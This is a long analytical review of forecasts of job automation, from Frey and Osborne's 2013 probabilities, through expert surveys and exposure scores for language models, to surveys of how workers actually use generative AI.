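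Arntz and colleagues give better evidence from a separate American survey that records occupations in more detail. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of these clerks do no group work and have no face-to-face contact in their jobs. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92 percent and the share was 4 percent. These figures don't depend on a cut-off, and they make it hard to believe that 98 percent is right for every bookkeeping clerk.

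Contact with people may not protect a job, since self-service tills, like cash machines before them, remove the conversation. Frey and Osborne later argued more generally that a job can disappear without a machine taking over its tasks as people perform them. They pointed out that lamplighters lost their jobs when cities installed electric lights controlled from substations, although nobody had built a robot to carry a ladder between gas lamps. Someone assessing the lamplighter's tasks one by one would have judged the job safe.

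The two sides are partly answering different questions. Arntz and colleagues estimated how much of today's work machines could take over if the work stayed as it is, which makes sense for the next few years. Frey and Osborne allowed for employers reorganising the work, as they often do over decades, but relied on the researchers' judgment of how far that could go. Arntz and colleagues also started from the 2013 probabilities, so if the original labels were wrong, their 9 percent estimate is wrong too.

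### Employment since 2013

The United States had roughly 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013. That refutes many of the headlines about Frey and Osborne's paper but not the paper itself, because they looked at the jobs machines might take over, not at new ones.

Employment has fallen in some high-risk occupations and grown in others. By the mid-2020s the United States had far fewer telemarketers, bank tellers and data entry workers, whose probabilities of automation were 98 or 99 percent. But it had more accountants (94 percent), restaurant cooks (96 percent) and drivers of heavy trucks (79 percent). The number of registered nurses, ranked among the least likely to be automated, also rose. In an OECD comparison that used a measure derived from the 2013 one, employment grew between 2012 and 2019 in both high-risk and low-risk occupations, though considerably more slowly in the high-risk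 ones.

The ranking thus seems to have partly predicted which occupations would do better than others, but it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to automation. Ageing populations need more nurses whatever computers can do, and companies have moved much telephone work abroad. The method's success with telemarketers and failure with accountants suggest that it worked best for jobs that consist mostly of one kind of task. Accountants prepare figures, but they also advise clients and sign off accounts, and cheaper calculation may have increased demand for their advice.

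### The authors' second look

In October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated what machines would soon be able to do. They concluded that AI could now overcome parts of all three bottlenecks, but that the bottlenecks would continue to limit automation for the foreseeable future without major breakthroughs.

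In 2013 Frey and Osborne had treated social intelligence as a single barrier to automation, but now they distinguished between in-person and remote contact. They wrote that, as a general rule, AI can potentially do tasks that people can do remotely. They expected telemarketers, call centre operators and travel agents to vanish. The 2013 ranking had given travel agents a 9.9 percent chance of automation, about the same as police patrol officers.

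Meeting people in person still seemed safe from automation to Frey and Osborne, particularly where trust builds up over years. They cited research showing that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines. They thought companies would use AI for one-off transactions and keep people for important relationships. Amazon already gave its largest suppliers a human account manager and left smaller contracts to software.

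Frey and Osborne accepted that AI could recombine existing ideas but doubted that it could make conceptual leaps. They argued that no one could have arrived at Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he submitted to a 1917 exhibition as a sculpture, by analysing impressionist paintings. They therefore expected AI to change the jobs of reporters, software developers and art directors, all rated low-risk in 2013, but not to replace them. They compared language models to satellite navigation, which let people who didn't know a city's streets drive for Uber. When Uber entered an American city, the hourly earnings of existing drivers fell by about 10 percent. If AI helps mediocre writers more than good ones, experienced writers may likewise keep their jobs but earn less.

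For perception and manipulation, they saw progress in computer vision but argued that the remaining problem was partly how little error people can accept. An invented reference in an essay can be corrected, but a fatal accident can't. They expected AI to spread first where mistakes do little harm or where engineers can simplify the surroundings, as in warehouses. The bottlenecks of 2013 were all things that machines couldn't do, but on this later argument a machine might drive or diagnose better than most people and still be too unreliable to put in charge.

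Parts of the 2023 essay became outdated faster than the original paper. Frey and Osborne suspected that language models were already close to their upper limit, because developers were running out of training text and the cost was enormous. Models have improved greatly since then. In 2013 they had put mathematicians' probability of automation at 4.7 percent, because developing new mathematical principles takes creative intelligence. AI has since solved long-open mathematical problems, and it is hard to argue that these results involve no conceptual leaps. Their argument about trust and the consequences of mistakes has held up better, because it didn't depend on models staying the same.

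### Forecasts for British public services

The consulting firm Deloitte turned the 2013 method into a forecast with a date. Deloitte's *The State of the State 2016-17* (2016), which drew on Frey and Osborne's estimates, concluded that automation could eliminate 861,000 British public-sector jobs by 2030 and save £17 billion a year in wages. According to a press release, Deloitte's *Automation set to transform public services* (2016), this was up to 16 percent of the workforce. Deloitte divided public employees into three types:

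| Type of role | Workers | Share of workforce | Probability of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative and operative, such as clerks and hospital porters | 1.3 million | 27% | 77% |
| Interactive, such as teachers, social workers and police officers | 2.6 million | 52% | 23% |
| Cognitive, such as finance directors and chief executives | 1.0 million | 20% | 14% |

Multiplying the number of workers of each type by their probability of automation gives about 1.7 million jobs, roughly twice Deloitte's total of 861,000. The difference arises at least partly because Deloitte counted only occupations it judged to be exclusively public, whereas the table also covers roles that exist in private companies.

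Deloitte also expected the number of local government administrators to fall from 87,000 in 2015 to 4,000 in 2030, care workers and home carers from 331,000 to 151,000, and nurses from 274,000 to 266,000. Managers of healthcare practices would fall from 10,000 to 2,000, although Deloitte classed them among the cognitive roles, which it considered the safest. This may be because British jobs are hard to match to American ones. Frey and Osborne's list has medical and health services managers at under 1 percent and administrative services managers at 73 percent, and a British practice manager could plausibly be matched to either.

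Less than four months later, Reform's *Work in progress* (2017) called for a smaller public workforce and estimated that at least 248,860 administrative roles in central government, the health service and the police were redundant. Reform is a think tank that Civil Service World described as right-leaning. Eichler (2017), in *Technology could make 250,000 admin roles redundant in public sector*, reported that the estimate relied on Oxford research and gave many routine administrative roles a 96 percent chance of automation, the same figure Frey and Osborne had given American office clerks and receptionists. Central government would lose about 132,000 posts over 10 to 15 years. In the health service outside primary care, 91,208 of 112,726 administrators could become redundant.

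Reform's total is much lower than Deloitte's mainly because it covers only administrators. Reform expected technology to assist doctors, nurses, teachers and police officers, though it also thought robots could take over up to 30 percent of what a doctor does.

Staff numbers have so far risen, contrary to the forecasts. The British public sector employed 5.3 million people in mid-2016 and more than 6 million in 2025. Over the same period the Civil Service grew from about 420,000 to about 550,000, whereas the Reform forecast, as Civil Service World described it, implied that central government would shrink. By 2025 the health service in England alone employed around 350,000 nurses and health visitors, well above Deloitte's 2030 figure for nurses, although the two counts use different definitions. The forecasts are not due for several years, but staff numbers would now have to reverse very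 abruptly for Deloitte's to prove correct.

Both organisations treated the probability that machines could do a job as the share of jobs that employers would cut by a certain date, which Frey and Osborne had declined to do. A list of what computers can do also leaves out the new work that Brexit and the pandemic gave British officials, and the extra care that an ageing population needed.

The growth in staff doesn't show whether the forecasts were right about the technology. Reform argued that the websites, chatbots and phone apps of 2017 could already replace the 250,000 administrators in its forecast, and blamed rigid hierarchies and fear of risk for the lack of change. If Reform was right, managers passed up a large saving for nearly a decade. But the administrators may have been doing things that no chatbot of 2017 could do, such as calming an angry patient at a reception desk or working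 out which of two conflicting records was correct. Headcounts fit both explanations equally well, so telling them apart requires evidence about what people in these jobs do all day.

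## Expert surveys on when AI will do particular tasks and jobs

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when AI would be able to do particular tasks and jobs. RAND had also asked experts for dates in 1964, but AI Impacts surveyed far more people, and they answered only once, without seeing each other's answers. AI has advanced so fast since 2023 that some of the forecasts can already be checked.

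### How the 2023 survey worked

The largest round took place in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They had about 18,500 working addresses and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of 16 minutes. Of the people they contacted, 2,778, or 15 percent, replied.

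With a response rate that low, the people who answered might differ from those who didn't. In *FAQ*, a 2025 reply to critics, Grace argues that this bias is probably small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. However, people working in industry were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Some people in industry may have known about unreleased systems.

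Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks from a list of 39, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could, within a year, build a system to do it, whether or not it chose to. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the task would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

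Grace and her colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person *i* gives to the task being feasible by year *t*. For each year, they averaged the probabilities of all *n* respondents:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The published date is the year in which F(t), the average of the researchers' probabilities, reaches 50 percent. Suppose one researcher is certain that machines will manage a task by 2040, and another is certain that they won't before 2100. The average reaches 50 percent in 2040, even though only one of them expects machines to manage the task by then. RAND's method treats such disagreements differently because it took the median of the years in which each expert saw an even chance.

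### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The survey also asked, in two ways, when AI would outdo people at everything. It asked 1,714 people about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked 774 others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

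In the average forecast, the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people reached 50 percent in 2047, but the chance that they could do so for every occupation did not reach 50 percent until 2116. This 69-year gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, and it is hard to see why machines that could do every task could not also do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than 60 years.

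The gap is not a product of the averaging. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) gives the median raw answers of the respondents who named a number of years:

| Probability | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 70 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 100 years |

Respondents who gave probabilities differed just as much in their answers about tasks and occupations. Their median answer was a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task within 40 years, but only a 10 percent chance of machines doing every occupation within 50 years.

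The year 2116 is a poor summary of what researchers believed. Adamczewski found that opinion about occupations was extremely polarised, with many respondents' curves giving a probability near zero for 2080 and 2100 and many others giving near certainty. Half of the respondents were never asked about any year after 2073, so their contribution to the 2116 date comes from extending a fitted curve. Adamczewski combined the two questions into a single forecast, which gives full automation a 20 percent chance of being feasible by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. Combining them makes sense only if the groups asked each question had the same event in mind.

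### Why the two dates differ

Small changes in wording affected the answers. People who named years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while people who gave probabilities put the same chance at 34 years. This effect was large, but much smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations.

The earlier questions may have affected the answers more. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave dates for four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and dated that too. The other group instead dated a few of the 39 tasks, most of which researchers expected AI to be able to do within ten years. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, suggests that people treated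 these examples as typical of all tasks or all occupations. If so, respondents who received harder tasks should also have given later dates for when AI could do all tasks. The essay proposes checking this in the existing data.

The jobs that respondents expected to last longest do not fit another possible explanation, that they pictured a "task" as something done on a screen and an "occupation" as something that also needs hands. When Grace and her colleagues sorted these answers into O\*NET's categories, the most common was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56 and management with 49. Respondents also expected AI researchers' jobs to become automatable later than surgeons' jobs. If they had thought the limits of robots were the main obstacle, they would presumably have named more electricians and fewer programmers.

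Some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace people, since "full automation of labor" sounds like an economic event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, describes the occupation forecast as requiring economic deployment, which the question excluded. If specialists reviewing the survey read it that way, respondents could easily have done the same. But beliefs about slow adoption don't explain the late date for AI researchers either, since AI companies would have strong reason to adopt a system that could do their own research.

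The essay leans towards a different explanation, that people think of a task as narrow and well specified, whereas an occupation includes responsibilities too broad or vague to list. The survey's forecasts about machine learning support this. Respondents expected AI to be able to conduct a study and write a publishable paper on it by 2042, but not to be able to do an AI researcher's whole job until after 2050. The gap therefore appears even within a desk job, where neither robotics nor employers' reluctance is an obvious obstacle. Lund and colleagues object that task lists miss judgment and the connections between items, which would justify at least some of the overall gap between tasks and occupations, but hardly seven decades. The order of the questions probably accounts for much of the rest.

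### The forecasts in late 2026

The table gives the year in which the average forecast reached a 50 percent probability. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), lists exact dates for the six tasks that researchers expected to take longest. The years for the two jobs are approximate and come from the jobs' positions in a chart ordered by date.

| Task or job | Even chance | Late 2026 |
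|---|---|---|
| Build a website that processes payments | By 2028 | Done; AI agents now write much larger programs |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | By 2033 | Not clearly done; robots can fold laundry, but usually more slowly |
| Retail salesperson | By about 2035 | Not done; online shops and self-service tills mostly remove the salesperson's tasks instead of performing them |
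| Truck driver | About 2035 | Partly done; driverless trucks run on some American routes, but people drive nearly all trucks |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not done |
| Conduct a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper | 2042 | Done or close; agents run experiments and write them up, with uneven judgment |
| Routinely prove new theorems worthy of top journals | 2045 | Largely done, though people still choose many of the questions |
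| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | Done; AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The researchers' forecasts for cognitive tasks were too late, by about two decades in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is one of the Millennium Prize problems that the survey gave as examples. The survey required a solution without further human input, so a proof that AI helped with may not be enough to meet its definition. But models have also solved other problems that had been open for decades, in some cases finding the whole argument themselves.

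An early arrival does not automatically make a forecast wrong, because even odds by 2050 leave some chance of success by 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a task with even odds after 27 years would have about a 7 percent chance of being done within three. For the theorems and the machine-learning paper, the figures would be 9 and 10 percent. The same advances in language models lie behind all three results, so they amount to one big surprise rather than three, though it concerned exactly the kind of work the respondents knew best.

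The surveyed experts also misjudged the order of events. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems, but mathematics has clearly not lagged that far behind. One likely reason is that developers can use a computer to check proofs and score an AI's attempts, whereas a novel becomes a bestseller only if enough readers buy it.

Progress on ordinary office work has been less dramatic. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of how well language models did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will succeed at most such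 tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030, though only at a minimally sufficient standard. Even one failure in ten would mean that a caseworker who calculates benefit payments had to check every case.

It is too early to judge the 2023 forecasts for physical work. None of the forecast dates has arrived, and the respondents expected slow progress in the first three years. Researchers had earlier predicted faster progress. In the 2016 survey, they expected AI to be better than people at driving trucks by 2027 (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide*). By 2023, the expected date was about eight years later.

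ChatGPT did little to change researchers' forecasts for driving. Among respondents who named years, the typical date for AI to be able to do truck drivers' jobs hardly moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the date for AI researchers' jobs came about 22 years closer. Respondents evidently saw the new language models as progress in thinking but not in controlling machines, and so far they have been right.

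The survey contains even less evidence about work with people. Of the four jobs, only retail sales consists mainly of dealing with the public. The clearest example among the 39 tasks is telephone banking, which the machine must do as well as human operators without annoying customers more than they do. AI Impacts did not ask for dates for teachers, nurses, social workers or police officers. It also told respondents to disregard any intrinsic advantage of being human, which excluded much of what might protect such jobs, such as a pupil's wish to please a teacher. Even an accurate forecast of machine performance would not establish whether a school would want the machine.

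### Adult-skills tests and the OECD's forecast for 2026

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, avoided some of these ambiguities by asking computer scientists whether AI could solve actual test questions. The questions came from the literacy and numeracy parts of PIAAC, the survey of adults' skills from which Arntz and colleagues took their data. Adults in many countries have answered the same questions, so the experts' judgments can be compared directly with human results.

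The OECD first collected these expert judgments in 2016 and did so again in 2021, before ChatGPT. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* concluded from the 2021 judgments that AI could outperform about 90 percent of adults in literacy. According to Media & Learning's *OECD report warns of education falling behind technology in new publication*, the experts also expected AI to be able to solve both tests completely by 2026.

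That forecast looks right. PIAAC tests everyday skills, such as finding a fact on a web page or working out a price, and the leading models of 2026 can do far harder tasks. The forecast was easier to make than most in the AI Impacts survey because it concerned fixed questions, covered only five years and started from tests on which machines already did well.

Success on these tests is less relevant to jobs than the OECD's comparison might suggest, because PIAAC measures skills that many tasks share but not how those tasks fit together in a job. A benefits caseworker reads letters and adds up incomes, but she also has to find out which letters are missing. Many workers use reading and arithmetic every day at or below the level that computers had reached by 2021, and most of them still have jobs.

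### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most detailed current forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer new questions every month about AI capability and adoption. The questions are meant to be precise enough that events can prove an answer wrong.

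In the panel's fourth wave, the median expert expected AI to score 14 percent on a hard coding benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The panelists had seen two more years of progress than the 2023 respondents, but they still expected AI to take years longer to improve at this kind of work than it did.

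Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress, however. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews predictions of AI progress in 2025. In aggregate, they were about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. Errors have less time to build up over one year than over five, and forecasters may have found it easier to extrapolate benchmark trends than to guess how much customers would spend.

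LEAP has also had trouble with ambiguous wording. The Institute at first reported a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Readers discussing *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, pointed out that nobody had asked for that probability. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow could still answer 23 percent if she expected about a quarter of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. The Institute corrected its report.

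Both organisations have continued their surveys. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Grace wrote in 2025 that its results were on the way. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presented LEAP's eighth wave. In that wave, panelists for the first time updated their answers to a question from the first wave, a year earlier. By repeating questions, researchers can check whether experts learn from their mistakes.

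The LEAP forecast most relevant to ordinary jobs is for the share of US working hours in which people use generative AI. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' report expects 18 percent in 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page based on the same question, also gives the panel's forecasts of 4 percent for 2025 and 8 percent for 2027. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar one, will provide the answer.

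The share of working hours assisted by AI is much lower than the share of workers who use it, because someone who asks a chatbot for help once a week counts as a user but adds very little to the total hours. In late 2024, AI assisted about 4 percent of American working hours. Henseke cites a rise in users from 26 to 43 percent of workers, and if assisted hours grew at the same rate, their share was close to 7 percent by early 2026. The true share may be higher, because people who have used a tool for a year probably use it more than beginners do. The panel's forecast of 8 percent for 2027 therefore looks low. Its forecast of 18 percent for 2030 is harder to judge, because further growth depends increasingly on occupations where few people have used AI so far.

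## Exposure scores for language models compared with actual use

Few people use AI in some of the occupations that researchers expected to use it heavily. Those expectations come mainly from exposure scores, especially those that Eloundou and colleagues gave to 19,265 tasks in O\*NET in 2023. Economists have since asked tens of thousands of workers how they use AI, so researchers can now compare the scores with actual use.

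### How to score a task

To score a task, a rater imagines a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and the best OpenAI model of early 2023. That model could take in about 2,000 words at a time and knew nothing about the past year unless the user supplied it. The rater then picks a label:

- E0, no exposure: the model cannot halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality. Tasks that need a high degree of human interaction also belong here.
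- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone could halve the time, for instance because the task amounts to writing, summarising or translating text.
- E2, exposure through added software: a chatbot alone would not be enough, but it is easy to imagine a program built on the model that would halve the time.

A separate label covers tasks that involve images, but Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in their analysis. Equal quality means the recipient would not notice or care that a model had helped with the work.

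Here is how three of the benefits caseworker's tasks might score:

| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write up interview notes for the case record | E1 | A chatbot can summarise and rewrite a short text |
| Evaluate an applicant's finances | E2 | The work requires payslips, current rules and agency records, which added software could search |
| Visit a home for a housing programme | E0 | Someone has to go there, look round and talk to the tenant |

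Eloundou and colleagues calculated three measures for each job from these labels. The lowest, α, is the share of tasks labelled E1. The middle measure, β, adds half the share labelled E2, and the highest, ζ, adds all of it. If the caseworker's job consisted of only these three tasks, weighted equally, α would be 33 percent, β 50 percent and ζ 67 percent.

Other tasks are harder to label. Interviewing an applicant looks like E0 because it involves a lot of personal contact, but the rubric's examples of E2 include software that suggests live replies to customer service agents. The time needed to check a draft also makes labelling harder. Suppose evaluating an applicant's finances takes an hour by hand, and software can draft the evaluation in five minutes. The task is exposed if the caseworker can check the draft in 25 minutes, but not if checking takes 40. The rubric has no rule for estimating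 checking time, and its worked examples label prescribing medicines E2 although a doctor still has to make the final decision.

The share of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on the measure. By the human ratings, 3 percent of American workers had at least half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, compared with 49 percent when tasks that need added software (E2) counted in full. The often quoted figure of 19 percent comes from β, which gives E2 tasks half weight to allow for the investment that new software requires. Eloundou and colleagues had no data showing that one half was the right weight.

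### Disagreement between raters

The tasks were rated by an early version of GPT-4, by the researchers themselves, and by annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that the human raters came from too narrow a range of occupations to judge unfamiliar work well.

For 81 percent of tasks, people and GPT-4 agreed on whether a chatbot alone was enough. Each said yes to only about 15 percent of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time if they had assigned their labels at random. Their agreement on ζ was much further above chance, at 82 percent compared with about 50 percent.

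Newer models disagree far more about exposure. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models rate the same tasks using the same rubric. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement fell as low as 57 percent. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists as 10 percent exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50 percent and Claude as 80 percent.

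E2 probably causes much of this, because there is no fixed limit to the software a rater might easily imagine. Scores should also rise as AI improves, but that cannot explain why models released within months of each other differ so much.

Using models as raters does not always produce such large gaps. For *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three recent models scored nearly 18,000 tasks with a different rubric, and their averages were 29, 30 and 34 on a 100-point scale. Ledingham and colleagues used eight models to score British government jobs and found only moderate agreement on the level of exposure. Models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, so even close agreement would not prove the scores right. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel (2026) argues that researchers should base ratings on outside evidence of what AI systems can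 do and reassess those ratings periodically.

Exposure scores depend as much on the definition of exposure as on the rater. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) adapted the rubric for Britain and lowered the required time saving from 50 to 25 percent, which by itself should make more jobs count as highly exposed. But it also counted only savings beyond what existing tools offer, and let a task be partly exposed. It found that 13 percent of British jobs had an exposure above one half, compared with 19 percent of American workers in the 2023 study.

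### Acemoglu's easy and hard tasks

Economists also use exposure scores to forecast growth. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise American total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, over ten years. His estimate is the product of three numbers:

exposed share × profitable share × cost saving = 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

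The exposed share, about 20 percent of tasks by economic value, comes from the ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. The profitable share comes from research on computer vision, which suggested that employers could profitably automate about 23 percent of exposed tasks within ten years. Acemoglu took the cost saving from two experiments, on professional writing and customer support, in which AI saved an average of about 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of all costs, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. The result is a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

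Acemoglu thought that even this was probably too high, because the experiments had tested easy-to-learn tasks. In such tasks, MIT Sloan explains, the action leads directly to the outcome and success is easy to measure. In a hard-to-learn task, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, the right decision depends on many details, and there may be no objective record of who decided well. An AI system has to learn largely from what human experts did, so it has less chance of surpassing them. Allowing for hard tasks lowered his estimate to below 0.53 percent.

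In public services, an agency can check whether a caseworker calculated a payment correctly. But when she decides that an applicant's confused account of his living arrangements is honest, nobody may ever learn whether she was right. Developers can therefore train a system on thousands of checked calculations, but they have no comparable set of checked judgments about honesty.

However, a task can have one of Acemoglu's two characteristics without the other. In mathematics, no single step leads directly to success, yet AI has advanced quickly because computers can check the finished proof. A reliable measure of success therefore seems to matter more than a simple link between action and outcome.

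*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects to the calculation itself and examines why Acemoglu's forecast is so much lower than those of many other economists. Acemoglu says AI could affect productivity through four channels, but his formula covers only two of them, the automation of more tasks and help for workers who still do them. It leaves out improvements to tasks that machines already do and entirely new tasks and products. The total therefore excludes a discovery that no human would have made, because it saves no one any time.

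The formula's three inputs also describe the technology of 2023 or earlier. Because the formula multiplies them, doubling each one would raise the result eightfold, to about 5 percent. The profitable share is the least reliable input, because computer vision systems often required special cameras and training for each site, whereas a caseworker can open a chatbot in a browser.

Later evidence suggests that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. In a 2024 survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, American workers reported time savings equal to 1.4 percent of all working hours. If all of that time went into extra output, and labour's share of costs was a little over half, productivity would rise by about 0.75 percent. That is more than Acemoglu expected in ten years, and the survey took place within two years of ChatGPT's release. But people may overestimate the time they save or spend some of it on breaks,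 so the survey is stronger evidence of potential gains than of actual growth.

### Who uses AI in the United States

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test of exposure scores. The researchers surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 respondents in each. Asking each worker about thousands of tasks would have been impractical, so they identified the worker's occupation and then showed the ten most important tasks that O\*NET lists for it. Workers ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then those for which they regularly used generative AI.

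By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit, because people may not notice AI built into other software, such as automatic writing suggestions.

Six exposure scores differed widely in how well they matched the share of users in each occupation. The best explained 53 percent of the differences between occupations and the worst less than 1 percent. Among the three measures from 2023, ζ explained 50 percent, β 40 percent and α only 5 percent. The poor result for α is understandable, since it was based on a chatbot that could not search the web or read a long document. Developers have since built much of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023, so ζ, which was meant as an upper limit, now fits best of the three.

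The best score dates from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Felten and colleagues built it by linking progress in different kinds of AI to the abilities each occupation needs. If it can still predict chatbot use, it may be measuring something general, such as how much of a job consists of thinking and handling information.

The scores are much worse at predicting what a particular person does:

| What ζ has to predict | Variation explained by ζ | Variation explained by the occupation or task itself |
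|---|---|---|
| Share of users in an occupation | 50% | – |
| Share of users for a task | 44% | – |
| Whether a given worker uses AI | 8% | 18% (occupation) |
| Whether a given worker uses AI for a given task | 3% | 11% (task) |

An exposure score gives everyone in an occupation the same number, but most of the variation between workers is within occupations. Even a perfect score could therefore explain only 18 percent of that variation (last column).

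Bick and colleagues describe AI use at work as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use AI, but the share exceeds 70 percent in only about one in six. The task with the highest rate of AI use, at 61 percent, is reading documents to gather technical information. Fewer than 3 percent of tasks have a rate above 50 percent. Even computer scientists, 87 percent of whom use AI, generally use it for only some of their work.

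To explain the gaps between exposure and use, Bick and colleagues propose a simple model. Worker *i* adopts AI for task *t* if

g(t) ≥ μ(t) + ξ(i) + ε(i,t)

Here g is the productivity gain, μ is a barrier that everyone doing the task faces, such as a ban on sharing confidential data, and ξ is a barrier specific to the worker, such as a lack of computer skills. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as one person finding AI easy to use for coding but hard to use for brainstorming. An exposure score estimates only g, so it will predict use badly where the terms on the right-hand side are unusually large or small.

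The largest shortfalls are in clerical work. Based on their exposure, 54 percent of receptionists and information clerks would be expected to use AI, but only 8 percent did. The figures were 61 and 17 percent for medical secretaries, and 56 and 27 percent for data entry workers. Several of the tasks with large shortfalls are common in public services, such as checking documents for compliance, evaluating the condition of patients or clients, and helping people get access to services. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, liability, rigid procedures and limited technical skills may explain the shortfalls, but they did not measure any of these.

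Workers in some occupations use AI more than expected. Among special education teachers, for example, 71 percent use it instead of the expected 39 percent. Bick and colleagues point to the freedom that such workers have in organising their work. That is plausible for teachers, but less so for construction equipment operators (61 percent instead of 20) and laundry workers (49 instead of 21). The researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and a figure based on so few answers can easily be ten points off by chance. The largest gaps among hundreds of occupations also tend to be the ones with the largest errors.

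Whether a worker uses AI for a task depends much more on the worker than on the task. The task explains 11 percent of the variation, and adding the worker's age, sex, race and education raises this only to 13 percent. Identifying the individual worker raises it to 44 percent. Some people use AI for most of what they do, while colleagues with similar tasks rarely use it.

One reason may be that people who have learned to use AI for one task find it easier to use for the next. Among current users, those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newcomers in the same occupation. But enthusiasts may both start earlier and use AI for more tasks. Bick and colleagues therefore looked at workers whose other tasks are ones for which most people use AI, whatever their own enthusiasm. They estimate that a 10-point rise in use for a worker's other tasks raises use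 for the remaining one by 5 to 7 points. If they are right, use will spread within occupations even if AI stops improving. The estimate holds only if enthusiasts do not choose jobs with more of these tasks, which is doubtful because the comparison controls only for broad groups of occupations.

### Exposure and workplaces in Europe

Henseke found a similar pattern in 35 European countries in 2024, when far fewer people used the tools. He sorted workers into five equal groups by the exposure of their occupation. The share using generative AI at work was 1.5 percent in the least exposed group and almost 25 percent in the most exposed, so even in the most exposed occupations most workers did not use it.

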